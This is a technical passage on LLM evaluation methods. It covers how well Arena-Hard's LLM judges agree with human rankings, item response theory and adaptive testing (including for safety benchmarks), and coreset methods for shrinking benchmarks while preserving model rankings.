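Li and colleagues report results for enough variants to show how much each choice matters. The last column is calculated from the Kendall correlations they give for the 20 models.

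| Arena-Hard scores | Human reference ranking | Confidence agreement | Spearman | Pairs in opposite order, of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | All English prompts | 90.9% | 93.2% | 19 |
| Unadjusted | Hard Prompts | 98.6% | 96.7% | 12 |
| Unadjusted | Hard Prompts, adjusted for style | 94.4% | 94.9% | 14 |
| Adjusted for style | Hard Prompts, adjusted for style | 98.6% | 98.6% | 6 |

Replacing the general reference with Hard Prompts removes 7 of the 19 reversals, and adjusting both sides for style removes another 6. Only the last row has a correlation of 98.6%, but the paper's conclusion describes that figure as agreement with "Chatbot Arena rankings", which a reader would naturally take to mean the general leaderboard.

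The comparison with Hard Prompts is a reasonable test of the judge. On demanding English prompts, GPT-4-Turbo and human voters ranked these 20 models in nearly the same order. Li and colleagues call this a more "in-distribution" comparison, meaning that both rankings are based on the same kind of prompt.

This comparison can't show that the selected prompts represent what users ask. If a selection rule favours prompts on which model A does unusually well, A gains on both the test and the reference. In the notation used earlier, the same Cov(w, d) enters both gaps, so comparing them can't reveal that advantage. A test could match Hard Prompts perfectly and still rank models wrongly for everyday use.

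The first row is the relevant one for that question, with 90.9% agreement and 19 reversed pairs. That is still a good result for a test that cost $20 a model. The 98.6% figure also doesn't show whether selection beats random sampling, since the researchers didn't compare any random set with the Hard Prompts ranking.

### Changing the judge

With the selected prompts held fixed, Li and colleagues tried four judges and one combination, comparing each with the general English ranking.

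| Judge | Confidence agreement | Separability | Spearman | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 90.9% | 87.4% | 93.2% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.8% | 82.1% | 95.2% | 0.064 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.7% | 83.7% | 77.0% | 0.170 |
| Llama-3-70B | 65.6% | 81.6% | 70.5% | 0.196 |
| GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro together | 91.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% | 0.065 |

Replacing GPT-4-Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge lowers agreement by 24 points, about as much as replacing the selected prompts with random ones. Good prompts didn't make up for a judge whose preferences differed from those of human voters. The four single judges differ by at most 6 points on separability but by up to 25 on agreement.

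LMSYS examined cases where GPT-4-Turbo and Claude disagreed. Claude tended not to rate one answer much better than another, and it graded errors in code and mathematics leniently, even when a small error made the whole answer wrong. On some coding questions it favored the answer that would teach the user more, while GPT-4-Turbo favored the more practical one. These differences in grading criteria persist from prompt to prompt, so they do not average out.

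Separability isn't evidence of validity. A judge that always chose the longer answer would rank models by how much they write. If the models' answers differed enough in length, the judge would separate nearly all of the models, with narrow confidence intervals and the same result every time.

In Raju and colleagues' test of ten models, two judges had the same separability but different agreement with Arena. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each separated 38 of the 45 model pairs. All 38 of GPT-4o's confident orderings matched Arena's, but four of Llama's were reversed, so its agreement was 66.7%, compared with 84.4% for GPT-4o.

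A judge's bias towards related models has the same effect. In *Decentralized Arena* (2025), a ranking with Llama-3-70B as the only judge put that model first and a later model from the same family second. Li and colleagues found a weaker bias with GPT-4-Turbo, which ranked OpenAI's models an average of 0.6 places higher than human voters did and Anthropic's 0.8 places lower. When they added Gemini 1.5 Pro as a second judge, both shifts reversed direction and shrank to 0.4 places.

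A judge that gives the same answers every time may be no better than one that doesn't. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, repeated its own verdicts with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Of the 21 judges, it also had the strongest preference for one position.

The choice of prompts can produce separation in the same way. Under Elo-style scoring, the Hungarian prompts separated models best of the 14 categories in Raju and colleagues' test. A set of only Hungarian prompts might therefore do well on separability, but it would rank models by how well they handle Hungarian.

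In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) criticize Arena-Hard more broadly. They had four judges rate pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict. The five ratings left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and around 90% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 without step-by-step reasoning. Most of the ratings were also so closely correlated that the judges seemed hardly to distinguish the criteria. Yet the Bradley–Terry step turned the same data into a smooth and very stable ranking.

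That is a good reason not to mistake stability for validity, but it doesn't show that the rankings are mostly noise. The five criteria are not those in Arena-Hard's original instructions, and the judges were weaker than the official one. A verdict may also reflect something real that the five ratings miss, and random error in single verdicts should shrink when a program combines hundreds of them. The study does show that readers can infer little from a neat ranking about what the judge was rewarding.

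### Later checks

In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval differ in both their prompts and their judging methods, so comparing their published results can't show which difference matters. They ranked 18 models on both sets of prompts using the same judge and method.

When each judge picked the better of two answers, all 12 judges came closer to the human ranking with Arena-Hard's prompts. The gain was small for strong judges. GPT-4-Turbo's Spearman correlation rose from 0.91 to 0.94, and the number of reversed pairs fell from 17 to 12 out of 153. Some weaker judges gained much more, such as Qwen-2.5-72B, whose correlation rose from 0.49 to 0.84. Harder prompts may widen the gaps between models, making a judge's errors less likely to reverse a pair. This would help weaker judges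 more because they make more errors.

The paper states that Arena-Hard's prompts "always" gave higher correlations, but its results show this for most combinations of judge and method, not all. When judges graded each answer separately and a Bradley–Terry fit turned the grades into a ranking, the correlation with Llama-3.1-70B as judge fell from 0.88 on AlpacaEval's prompts to 0.72 on Arena-Hard's. With Mixtral as judge, it fell from 0.48 to 0.27. The comparison is also between two curated sets, because AlpacaEval's 805 prompts come from several research test sets rather than a random sample of user requests.

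Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. They tested Arena-Hard v2.0 on 22 models with DeepSeek-V3 as judge, using each model in turn as the baseline. The average Kendall correlation with Arena's human ranking was 0.48, which means about a quarter of the model pairs were in the opposite order. For the original benchmark and its 20 models, the share was a tenth.

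The two figures aren't directly comparable because the newer study used an unofficial judge, included the creative-writing prompts and made no adjustment for style. It also covered a later group of models, which may be closer together. But it shows that the high correlations from 2024 don't automatically carry over to the new version.

The choice of baseline also made a large difference, with correlations ranging from 0.32 with o3, the strongest model, to 0.58 with Qwen3 32B. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave little information about how the others compared. But when the same judge compared every pair of models directly, the resulting ranking had an average correlation of 0.90 with the baseline rankings. Most of the disagreement with human voters must therefore come from the judge, the prompts or differences between the voters' priorities and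 the judge's, rather than from the baseline.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated how many prompts it takes to detect a small difference between two models, where one wins 55% of the prompts on which their results differ. An 80% chance of detecting it requires 617 such prompts. With an average baseline, the two models' results differ on only 54% of prompts, so the full set would need over 1,100 prompts, compared with the benchmark's 750. A method that also uses the size of each win would still need about 930.

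Other results confirm that closely matched models are the hardest to rank. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, agreement with the human ranking fell by 25 points when they kept only pairs of models within about 40 Arena rating points of each other. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), judges graded answers on a scale. When the comparison included only ten current frontier models, differences between the models accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of four sets of prompts.

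## Choosing prompts from past results with item response theory

The results of models that have already answered a prompt show whether it separates strong models from weak ones, which is not clear from its wording. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams taken by people, uses these results to estimate each model's ability together with each prompt's difficulty and discrimination. A program can then pick the most useful prompts for measuring a particular model.

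### The two-parameter model

The version in widest use gives each model an ability θ and each prompt a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = logistic(a(θ − b)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This resembles the Bradley–Terry formula, with the prompt's difficulty in place of the opponent's score. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of success, and the discrimination sets how fast that chance changes as ability rises or falls from there. On a prompt with difficulty b = 1 and discrimination a = 1.5, a model of ability 0 succeeds 18% of the time and a model of ability 2 succeeds 82%. With a = 0.5, the figures are 38% and 62%, so the prompt separates the two models much less clearly.

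Fitting starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each prompt, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the whole table most probable. Land and Bikel (2026) explain in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that the table doesn't fix the scale of these values. Adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by a positive constant and dividing every discrimination by it. Researchers therefore set the scale by convention, usually by giving the models' abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then keep the prompts' difficulties and discriminations fixed, and can estimate a new model's ability from its answers to any of the prompts.

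Ranking models by estimated ability can give a different order than ranking them by accuracy, even when every model answers every prompt. The two-parameter formula orders models by a count of correct answers weighted by each prompt's discrimination, whereas accuracy weights all prompts equally. In the notation used earlier, w(x) is the prompt's discrimination divided by the average discrimination, so a model moves up if its advantage is largest on the most discriminative prompts. Difficulty doesn't affect these weights and matters only when models answer different prompts.

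### Why the hardest prompt is not the most informative

Fisher information measures how much one answer narrows down a model's ability:

information = a²P(1 − P)

P(1 − P) is largest when success and failure are equally likely, and falls towards zero as either becomes certain. The table compares three prompts.

| Prompt | Chance of success at ability 1 | Information at ability 1 | Information at ability 3 |
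|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5, b = 1 | 50% | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| a = 1.5, b = 3 | 5% | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| a = 0.5, b = 1 | 50% | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The prompt with b = 3 is the hardest, but for a model of ability 1 it provides less than a fifth as much information as the first prompt, because the model will almost certainly fail it. The last prompt has the right difficulty but discriminates so weakly that a success or a failure is weak evidence of the model's ability. For a model of ability 3, the hardest prompt provides the most information, so no single set of hard prompts can be the most informative for every model.

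The standard error of an ability estimate is one over the square root of the total information. Reducing it to 0.3 for a model of ability 1 takes about 20 prompts like the first, 110 like the second or 178 like the third.

### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test chooses each prompt based on the model's answers so far. The program starts with a guess at the model's ability, usually the average of 0, and picks the prompt that gives the most information at that ability. It records whether the model succeeds, re-estimates the ability from all the answers, and picks again from the unused prompts. It stops after a set number of prompts or when the standard error of the estimate is small enough.

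Suppose every prompt has a = 1.5, and the program starts by assuming that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first prompt has difficulty 0. A correct answer raises the ability estimate to 0.49, so the program next picks a prompt with difficulty near 0.5. If the model gets that one wrong, the estimate drops to 0.13, and the third prompt has difficulty near 0.13. The estimate changes by smaller amounts as answers accumulate.

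The number of prompts needed depends on the model. Hofmann and colleagues used their adaptive method, Fluid Benchmarking, to test one model throughout its training. They stopped each test when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. The test needed about 20 prompts at the start of training and more than 80 midway.

### Comparing models that answered different prompts

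An adaptive test gives stronger models harder prompts, so most models get roughly half of them right. The ranking therefore has to use the estimated abilities instead of raw scores. Suppose model A gets 60% right on prompts of difficulty 0 and model B gets 50% right on prompts of difficulty 1, all with discrimination a = 1.5. A's ability is about 0.27 and B's is 1, so B ranks higher despite its lower score. Because the result depends on which prompts the program chose, *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, recommends recording every selection and stating how the final score was calculated.

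The comparison assumes measurement invariance, which means that a prompt has the same difficulty and discrimination for every model, so models of equal ability have the same chance of success on it. The earlier work on near-tied models found questions that favour some model families over others of equal ability, so the assumption holds only approximately. The testing procedure also has to be the same. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combined results from two leaderboards on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, and found systematic shifts in ability between the leaderboards' testing procedures.

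When researchers fit groups of prompts separately, each group gets its own scale, and they need something the groups share to connect the scales. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, split large benchmarks into batches to save computing time. Every model had answered every question, so they could shift and stretch the scales until the models' ability estimates matched across batches.

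If the groups have no models in common, shared prompts can serve the same purpose. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) uses anchor prompts that behave alike in English and in other languages. The researchers first removed prompts that nearly all or nearly none of the models answered safely, then tested the rest for differences between languages.

### Fluid Benchmarking against random selection

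Hofmann and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 models on six benchmarks: ARC Challenge, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. They left out fine-tuned models because clusters of near-copies could distort the fit. They then tested six other models using between 61 and 94 checkpoints (versions saved during training) for each. They fitted each benchmark separately because a single scale for all six made one model appear to improve on TruthfulQA while it was becoming less truthful.

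One measure was how well a checkpoint's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same skill, reported as the average distance between the two ranks. Another was how much scores fluctuated during training. The researchers added up the sizes of all the rises and falls and divided by the net improvement, so a steady climb scores about 1. Lower values are better on both measures.

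To find out where the gains came from, the study included an intermediate method that drew questions at random but scored the answers on the ability scale.

| Measure | Method | 10 questions | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance | Random, scored by accuracy | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| | Random, scored by ability | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
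| Variation | Random, scored by accuracy | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| | Random, scored by ability | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| | Fluid Benchmarking | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

The ability scale mainly helped to predict results on other benchmarks, while adaptive choice mainly made the scores steadier. With 100 questions, the scale reduced the rank distance by 6.3 and adaptive choice reduced it by another 1.9. The scale reduced variation by 2.0 and adaptive choice reduced it by 11.7.

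The first of these gains from adaptive choice is less certain than the second. The rank distance got worse when the number of random questions rose from 50 to 100, which suggests that luck can shift these figures by a point or two. The ability scale alone also did not reliably reduce noise. With 100 random questions, it increased the variation on three of the six benchmarks and tripled it on HellaSwag.

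By 500 questions, the three methods had similar rank distances. Ranking models by accuracy on the full benchmarks gave a rank distance of 9.1, no better than ranking them by accuracy on 500 random questions, so asking more questions would not have closed the remaining gap.

Fluid Benchmarking also did better than several fixed selections of the same size. Metabench, a subset chosen with item response theory, had a rank distance of 8.7, close to Fluid Benchmarking's 8.6, but its scores varied more than three times as much. MAGI, a hard version of MMLU with 1,848 questions, had a rank distance of 14.5, against 8.3 for Fluid Benchmarking. This is consistent with the information formula, since very hard questions provide little information about models that fail most of them. The comparison with Anchor Points, a 50-question subset, looks unreliable because its published figures are identical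 to those for random sampling on all the measures, which may be a copying error.

These results all come from models in training, whose ability changes a great deal between the first and last checkpoints. They don't show how well the method would rank finished models of nearly equal ability.

### Low discrimination and wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key lowers a question's discrimination. Strong models give the right answer and are marked wrong, so success no longer rises with ability. An adaptive test seldom picks such questions because a question's information depends on the square of its discrimination.

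Hofmann and colleagues checked this on MMLU, using an earlier project's list of the benchmark's errors. A random set of 100 contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, and a set chosen by Fluid Benchmarking contained 0.01.

Land and Bikel looked for such errors in the answers of 114 models to almost 21,000 questions. Of the 100 questions with the lowest discrimination, 95% were mislabelled, but among the lowest 200 the share fell to 72.5%. They did better with an item response model with two more parameters, one for lucky guesses and one for the ceiling, the highest success rate even a very strong language model can reach. For each question, they compared how well a ceiling of 1 and a ceiling of 0 fitted the results. Of the 200 questions where 0 fitted better by the widest margin, 95% were mislabelled.

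These percentages depend on GPT-5.4, which combined several strong models' judgments to decide which labels were wrong. A correctly labeled question could produce the same pattern of results if strong models all tend to get it wrong. Low discrimination is a good reason to have a person check a question, but not to delete it automatically.

### Adaptive tests of finished models

Li, Tang and colleagues used the results of more than 3,000 finished models on five benchmarks. They added a guessing parameter to the item response model and stopped each test once the model had answered at least 30 questions and the standard error of its ability estimate was low enough. On HellaSwag, 41 adaptive questions out of 5,600 estimated full-benchmark ability with an average error of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random questions. On TruthfulQA, the error was 0.064 with 48 adaptive questions and 0.103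 with 100 random ones.

The advantage in precision mostly disappeared when the tests were used to estimate ordinary accuracy. The average error on TruthfulQA was 2.3 percentage points for the adaptive test and 2.1 for the random one, and on WinoGrande it was 4.8 and 4.9. The adaptive tests still needed fewer questions, 48 and 70 instead of 100.

They also ranked the models by ability and by accuracy, using all the questions both times, so any changes in rank came from the scale alone. Depending on the benchmark, between 23% and 31% of models moved by more than ten places. Ten places is a small move in a list of 3,000, and ability and accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.96 on HellaSwag.

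When the researchers split each benchmark in half, rankings by ability were slightly more consistent between the halves than rankings by accuracy. The correlation rose from 0.943 to 0.981 on WinoGrande but barely changed on HellaSwag. Related tests provide better evidence that the reordering is meaningful. The correlation between rankings on GSM8K and on MMLU's elementary mathematics questions was 0.50 by accuracy and 0.74 by ability.

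In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) extended adaptive testing to tasks such as summarising and translating, whose scores can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, including grades from an LLM judge. The expected score μ is logistic(θ − b), and actual scores have variance kμ(1 − μ) around it. The noise level k plays the role of 1/a². They estimated one k for each combination of dataset and metric, so their program chooses prompts by difficulty alone.

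The program ranks several models together and gives more prompts to those whose order is still unclear. It stops when confidence in the order of every neighbouring pair reaches 95% or when the budget runs out, and it reports any pair still uncertain as a tie. The researchers used 21 models and nine combinations of dataset and metric. Each time, they calibrated the prompts on 17 models and ranked the other four using about 20 prompts per model.

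The adaptive rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.75 with the rankings from the full datasets, which means that about one pair of models in eight was in the wrong order. Random prompts at the same cost reached 0.62. A fixed set of discriminative prompts reached 0.71. The fixed set and the adaptive method each did best on four of the nine combinations, so adapting the prompts to each model helped only slightly here.

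The program was right on 99% of the pairs it did not call ties. But it called 51% of pairs ties, whereas the full datasets left only 26% undecided. The 99% accuracy therefore applies to about half of the pairs, presumably the easier half.

The adaptive method had a clearer advantage on models from companies not used in calibration. Balkır and colleagues calibrated the prompts on models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, then ranked one model each from Mistral, Alibaba and Amazon. The average correlation was 0.76 for the adaptive method, 0.63 for the fixed set and 0.58 for random prompts. On TruthfulQA, the fixed set put the three models in nearly the reverse of the correct order. With only three models, though, one misordered pair changes these correlations a lot.

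Each new test used 2% of the prompts, but calibration took the equivalent of 68 full runs, so the method starts to save money after about 70 evaluations on the same dataset. That is a small number for a popular leaderboard, but a team that wants to compare five models once would do better to run the full test.

### Safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks test, for example, whether a model refuses harmful requests. A safe response counts as a correct answer, and θ measures how safely a model behaves.

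In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks. They repeatedly set aside ten models, estimated the prompts' item response parameters from the other models' results, and compared the short test's ranking of the ten with the full benchmark's. On AIR-Bench 2024, six adaptively chosen prompts out of 5,694 gave a Spearman correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random prompts. With around 50 prompts, random selection did almost as well as adaptive selection. AIR-Bench has only a few highly discriminative prompts, so the adaptive test has little advantage once it has used them.

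Results on the other benchmarks were less favourable to the adaptive method. On HarmBench, 17 adaptively chosen prompts reached 0.90 and 17 random ones reached 0.92. On SafetyBench, random selection passed 0.90 with about 556 questions, while the adaptive method was still at 0.82 with 3,000.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested adaptive prompt selection on 192 models and eight benchmarks. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten adaptively chosen prompts, 97–99% fewer than each full benchmark, predicted the full scores with 18–34% less error than ten random prompts. The resulting model rankings had correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full-benchmark rankings. With 50 prompts, random selection predicted scores as well as or better than adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

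The two studies differ on whether adaptive selection helps on HarmBench. Both results may be right, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted on over twice as many models and measured errors in scores, while Spagliardi and colleagues compared rankings of ten models. They agree that adaptive selection helps most with very short tests. With a few hundred prompts, it may gain little over random selection.

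The advantage lasted longer for a combined score on all eight benchmarks. An adaptive test with 25 prompts reproduced the ranking with a correlation of 0.92, while random selection needed 75 to 100 prompts to do the same. But the eight benchmarks measure at least two or three different abilities, so a combined ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets.

### Too few models to fit on

A school exam may have thousands of test takers, while a benchmark often has thousands of questions and only a few dozen models. With so few models, estimates of a and b are unreliable. Choosing the prompts with the highest estimated discrimination makes the problem worse, because it favours prompts whose discrimination was overestimated by chance.

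Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how well discrimination estimates carry over to other models by splitting their models into two halves and estimating each prompt's discrimination separately in each half. They took the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half and looked up the same prompts in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the prompts kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. The share rose to 68% when the researchers added prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values.

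This may explain the poor result on SafetyBench. Spagliardi and colleagues had 29 models for its 11,435 questions and set ten aside, leaving 19 to fit on. With so few models, much of the wide variation in the estimated discriminations could be noise, though the researchers treat it as a sign that adaptive selection should work well.

The one-parameter model, which gives every prompt the same discrimination, needs less data, but its difficulty estimates are still coarse when few models have been tested. Sun and colleagues used it to estimate difficulty from 12 models for most of their benchmarks. Between 0 and 12 models can answer each question correctly, so the method can distinguish at most 13 levels of difficulty. The researchers chose models of very different strengths and checked how the estimates changed when they left one model out.

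Testing the same model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem because, as Takayama and Shimizu point out, it makes that model's results more precise without adding another test taker. A long leaderboard can also contain less independent evidence than its length suggests. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses 1,000 leaderboard models, but these include only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of model family and size. Related models tend to make the same mistakes, so the paper's estimates of difficulty and discrimination are probably less certain than they would be with 1,000 unrelated models, although the paper treats the overlap as harmless for these estimates.

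### Prompts fitted on old models

The numbers a and b describe how a prompt worked for the models used in the fit. If none of those models could answer a question, the fit can establish only that it is very hard. Hofmann and colleagues note that all such questions get the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test of a much stronger model soon reaches these questions and has no way to rank them by difficulty when that ranking would be most useful.

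Li, Tang and colleagues tested how well the method works on newer models, using a set of science questions called ARC. They estimated the prompts' parameters from 2,998 models released before May 2024, then tested 322 later models. At the strictest stopping rule, the average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random and 0.091 when they held out a whole model family. The method still worked, but the later models were much closer to the original group than the strongest models of 2026 are.

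The remedy is to refit the prompts regularly, but each new scale must then be linked to the old one. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a method that fits each period separately and then links the periods through the questions they share. The method gives more weight to questions with more responses and drops any whose estimates have not settled.

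### Leaked prompts

A question has leaked when it has appeared in a model's training data. Suppose a question had difficulty b = 2 and discrimination a = 1.5 before it leaked. A model of ability 0 should get it right about 5% of the time, but a model that has memorised the answer always gets it right, so its estimated ability rises. An adaptive test then gives it a harder question. The error grows if that question has leaked too, but otherwise the model will probably get it wrong and the estimate will fall again.

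Such mistakes average out less in short tests. With ten prompts at the model's own level and a = 1.5, changing one wrong answer to a right one raises the estimated ability by about 0.27. With 100 prompts, the change is about 0.03.

The main finding of *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), stated in its title, is reassuring for leaderboards that average over whole benchmarks, but less so for a ten-question test. Adaptive tests also tend to reuse the most informative questions, and Fluid Benchmarking always starts with the same one. Balkır and colleagues warn that developers could train their models on the questions most likely to come up. To make the choice less predictable, Li, Tang and colleagues pick at random from the five most informative questions at each step.

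Wrong answer keys can help reveal a leak, because a model has little reason to agree with them unless it has seen them. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model trained to score other models' answers, agreed with the key on 78% of the questions they had flagged as mislabelled, compared with 38% for similar models. The difference could come from leaked questions or from tuning the model too closely to the benchmark, and the answers alone can't show which.

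## Shrinking a benchmark while keeping its ranking

A coreset is a small subset of a benchmark's prompts that stands in for the full benchmark. Every model answers the same prompts, unlike in an adaptive test, where each model gets different ones. Building a coreset requires choosing which prompts to keep and how to estimate a model's full score from its results on them. The simplest method is to sample prompts uniformly at random and average the model's results. A more elaborate method is worth using only if it does better than this baseline.

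### How well a random subset does

In *Random Is Almost Enough?*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) drew thousands of random subsets from each of 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, scores from a random 20% of the questions differed from the full score by 2.1 percentage points on average, and scores from a random 2% differed by 7.4 points. Most subsets came close to the full score, but a few missed by much more.

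The bad draws happen because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. If a subset contains too many easy ones, every model's score rises together, and testing more models doesn't average the error away. A rise that all models share leaves their order alone, though. Suppose each model's results vary across questions with standard deviation σ, and any two models' results have a correlation of ρ. For k random questions from a much larger benchmark:

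standard error of one model's score = σ / √k

standard error of the gap between two models = σ × √(2(1 − ρ) / k)

A higher correlation between two models' scores across prompts makes the estimated gap between them more precise. The score errors that most coreset studies report can therefore overstate the damage to the ranking.

For models that answer about 60% of questions correctly, σ is 0.49. If ρ is 0.5, the true gap between two models must be at least 13 points for ten random questions to put them in the right order 80% of the time. The required gap falls to 2.6 points with 250 questions and 1.3 points with 1,000.

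In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) used public results for up to 470 models to find how far apart two models must score on the full benchmark for a subset to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten random questions from MMLU, this gap was 20 points. With about 250 questions, it was 2 points or less on MMLU, on its harder successor MMLU-Pro and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 24 difficult tasks. At that size, random subsets did about as well as the four selection methods in the study.

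### Clustering questions by past answers

The early methods selected questions that could represent others. Anchor points, a 2024 method, uses the results of models that have already been tested on the whole benchmark. It groups questions that those models answered alike, keeps the one at the centre of each group, and weights it by the group's size. If every model either passes all 50 questions in a group or fails all 50, one of them can represent the rest.

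tinyBenchmarks, also from 2024, groups questions by properties estimated with item response theory and predicts the model's results on the questions it skipped. Metabench followed in 2025. It divides the range of model abilities into intervals and keeps the most informative question for each.

Yauney and colleagues found that clustering helped most when the subset was very small. With ten BIG-Bench Hard questions, anchor points could reliably order models 6 points apart, while the other methods needed a gap of about 15. With ten MMLU questions, tinyBenchmarks needed a gap of 12.5 points and random selection needed 20. Even these smaller gaps are usually much larger than those between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

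The anchor points method also stopped improving as the subset grew, and at 1,000 questions it was the least reliable method. On MMLU-Pro, 47% of the method's 1,000 groups contained a single question, while the largest 100 groups contained half of all the questions, so 100 selected questions represented half the benchmark.

### Better questions or better estimates

A method may reproduce full scores well because it picked good questions or because it made better use of the answers. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, separated these two explanations by testing 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. They randomly set aside a quarter of the models and used the rest, the source models, to choose questions and fit the estimates. Each method then estimated the full scores of the set-aside models from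 50 questions.

One of the methods draws the 50 questions at random and fits a regression:

estimated full score = constant + sum of (weight × result) over the 50 questions

Ridge regression finds the weights that best predict the source models' full scores, with a penalty on large weights to keep the fit from following chance patterns. Questions whose results track the full score closely get more weight.

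The table gives the average error in percentage points for seven of the methods. In the last column, the source models were the weaker half of all models, and the new models were the top 30%.

| Choice of questions | Estimate of the full score | Error, similar models | Error, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random | Ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets | Ridge regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
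| Anchor points | Average weighted by group size | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Anchor points | Linear regression | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks | Item response theory and weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random | Average corrected by predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 |

For similar models, nearly all of the gain in this test came from changing how scores were estimated. Replacing the average with a regression cut the error on random questions from 4.8 to 2.9 points. Choosing the best of 10,000 random sets cut it by only another 0.2 points. Anchor points with its original weighted average did no better than random questions with a plain average.

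In Zhang and colleagues' averaged results, the plain average of 100 random questions was off by 3.3 points, worse than regression on 50. This contradicts their claim that random sampling with twice as many questions beats every other method, even on similar models.

In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) found that selection mattered more. They treat each question as a possible predictor in a regression and choose the set with a standard statistical procedure called minimum redundancy maximum relevance. It starts with the question whose results are most informative about a model's full score. At each later step, it divides how informative each remaining question is about the full score by its average overlap with the questions already chosen, and adds the question with the highest ratio.

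Their regression also accounts for pairs of questions, since getting two particular questions right may indicate more than the two results added together. The data came from two public leaderboards, the Open LLM Leaderboard (448 models on seven benchmarks) and HELM-Lite (about 80 models on six). The researchers fitted everything on 15, 30 or 50 source models and kept 5%, 10% or 15% of the questions.

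With 30 or 50 source models, the procedure gave smaller errors and higher rank correlations than the alternatives, including the best of 10,000 random sets. It did less well with 15 source models, which were too few to identify the informative questions. In that case tinyBenchmarks, which uses a more representative spread of questions, had lower errors but ranked models less well. On summarisation tasks, which give partial credit, the procedure was not consistently better than the best of 10,000 random sets.

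Both studies agree that the estimation method matters. Bowyer and colleagues kept the questions that anchor points and tinyBenchmarks had chosen but replaced the final step with their own regression, and both methods improved. Good estimation therefore seems to matter most, and careful selection also helps when there are enough source models.

### When the new model is stronger

The last column of the table is closer to how developers use benchmarks, since a new model is often better than the ones before it. In that column, regression on random questions had an error of 13.6 points, about three times that of the plain average. The plain average was as accurate as before because it doesn't use the source models.

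Regression causes part of the problem by pulling unusual results towards the average. Suppose the source models average 45% and the regression moves every estimate 30% of the way back to that average. A new model that gets 55% on the subset receives an estimate of 52%, a sensible allowance for luck. A model that gets 90% receives an estimate of 76.5%, which would still rank it above the old models, but below a rival that scored 80% on the full benchmark. Real regressions weight questions separately and don't shrink estimates so evenly, but Bowyer and colleagues saw the same pattern, with estimates too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. They advise against using their subsets on models far outside the range of the source models.

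The exception in Zhang and colleagues' test was the method in the table's last row, augmented inverse propensity weighting. A program learns to predict the new model's result on each question from the source models' results on it. The predictions then correct the plain average:

estimate = average on the n questions asked + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for the questions not asked − average prediction for those asked)

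Suppose a model gets 60% on 50 questions from a benchmark of N = 10,000, and the program predicts 62% on those questions and 58% on the others. The 50 questions look about 4 points easier than the rest, so the estimate for the whole benchmark is 56%. If the predictions are uninformative, this estimate is about as accurate as the plain average.

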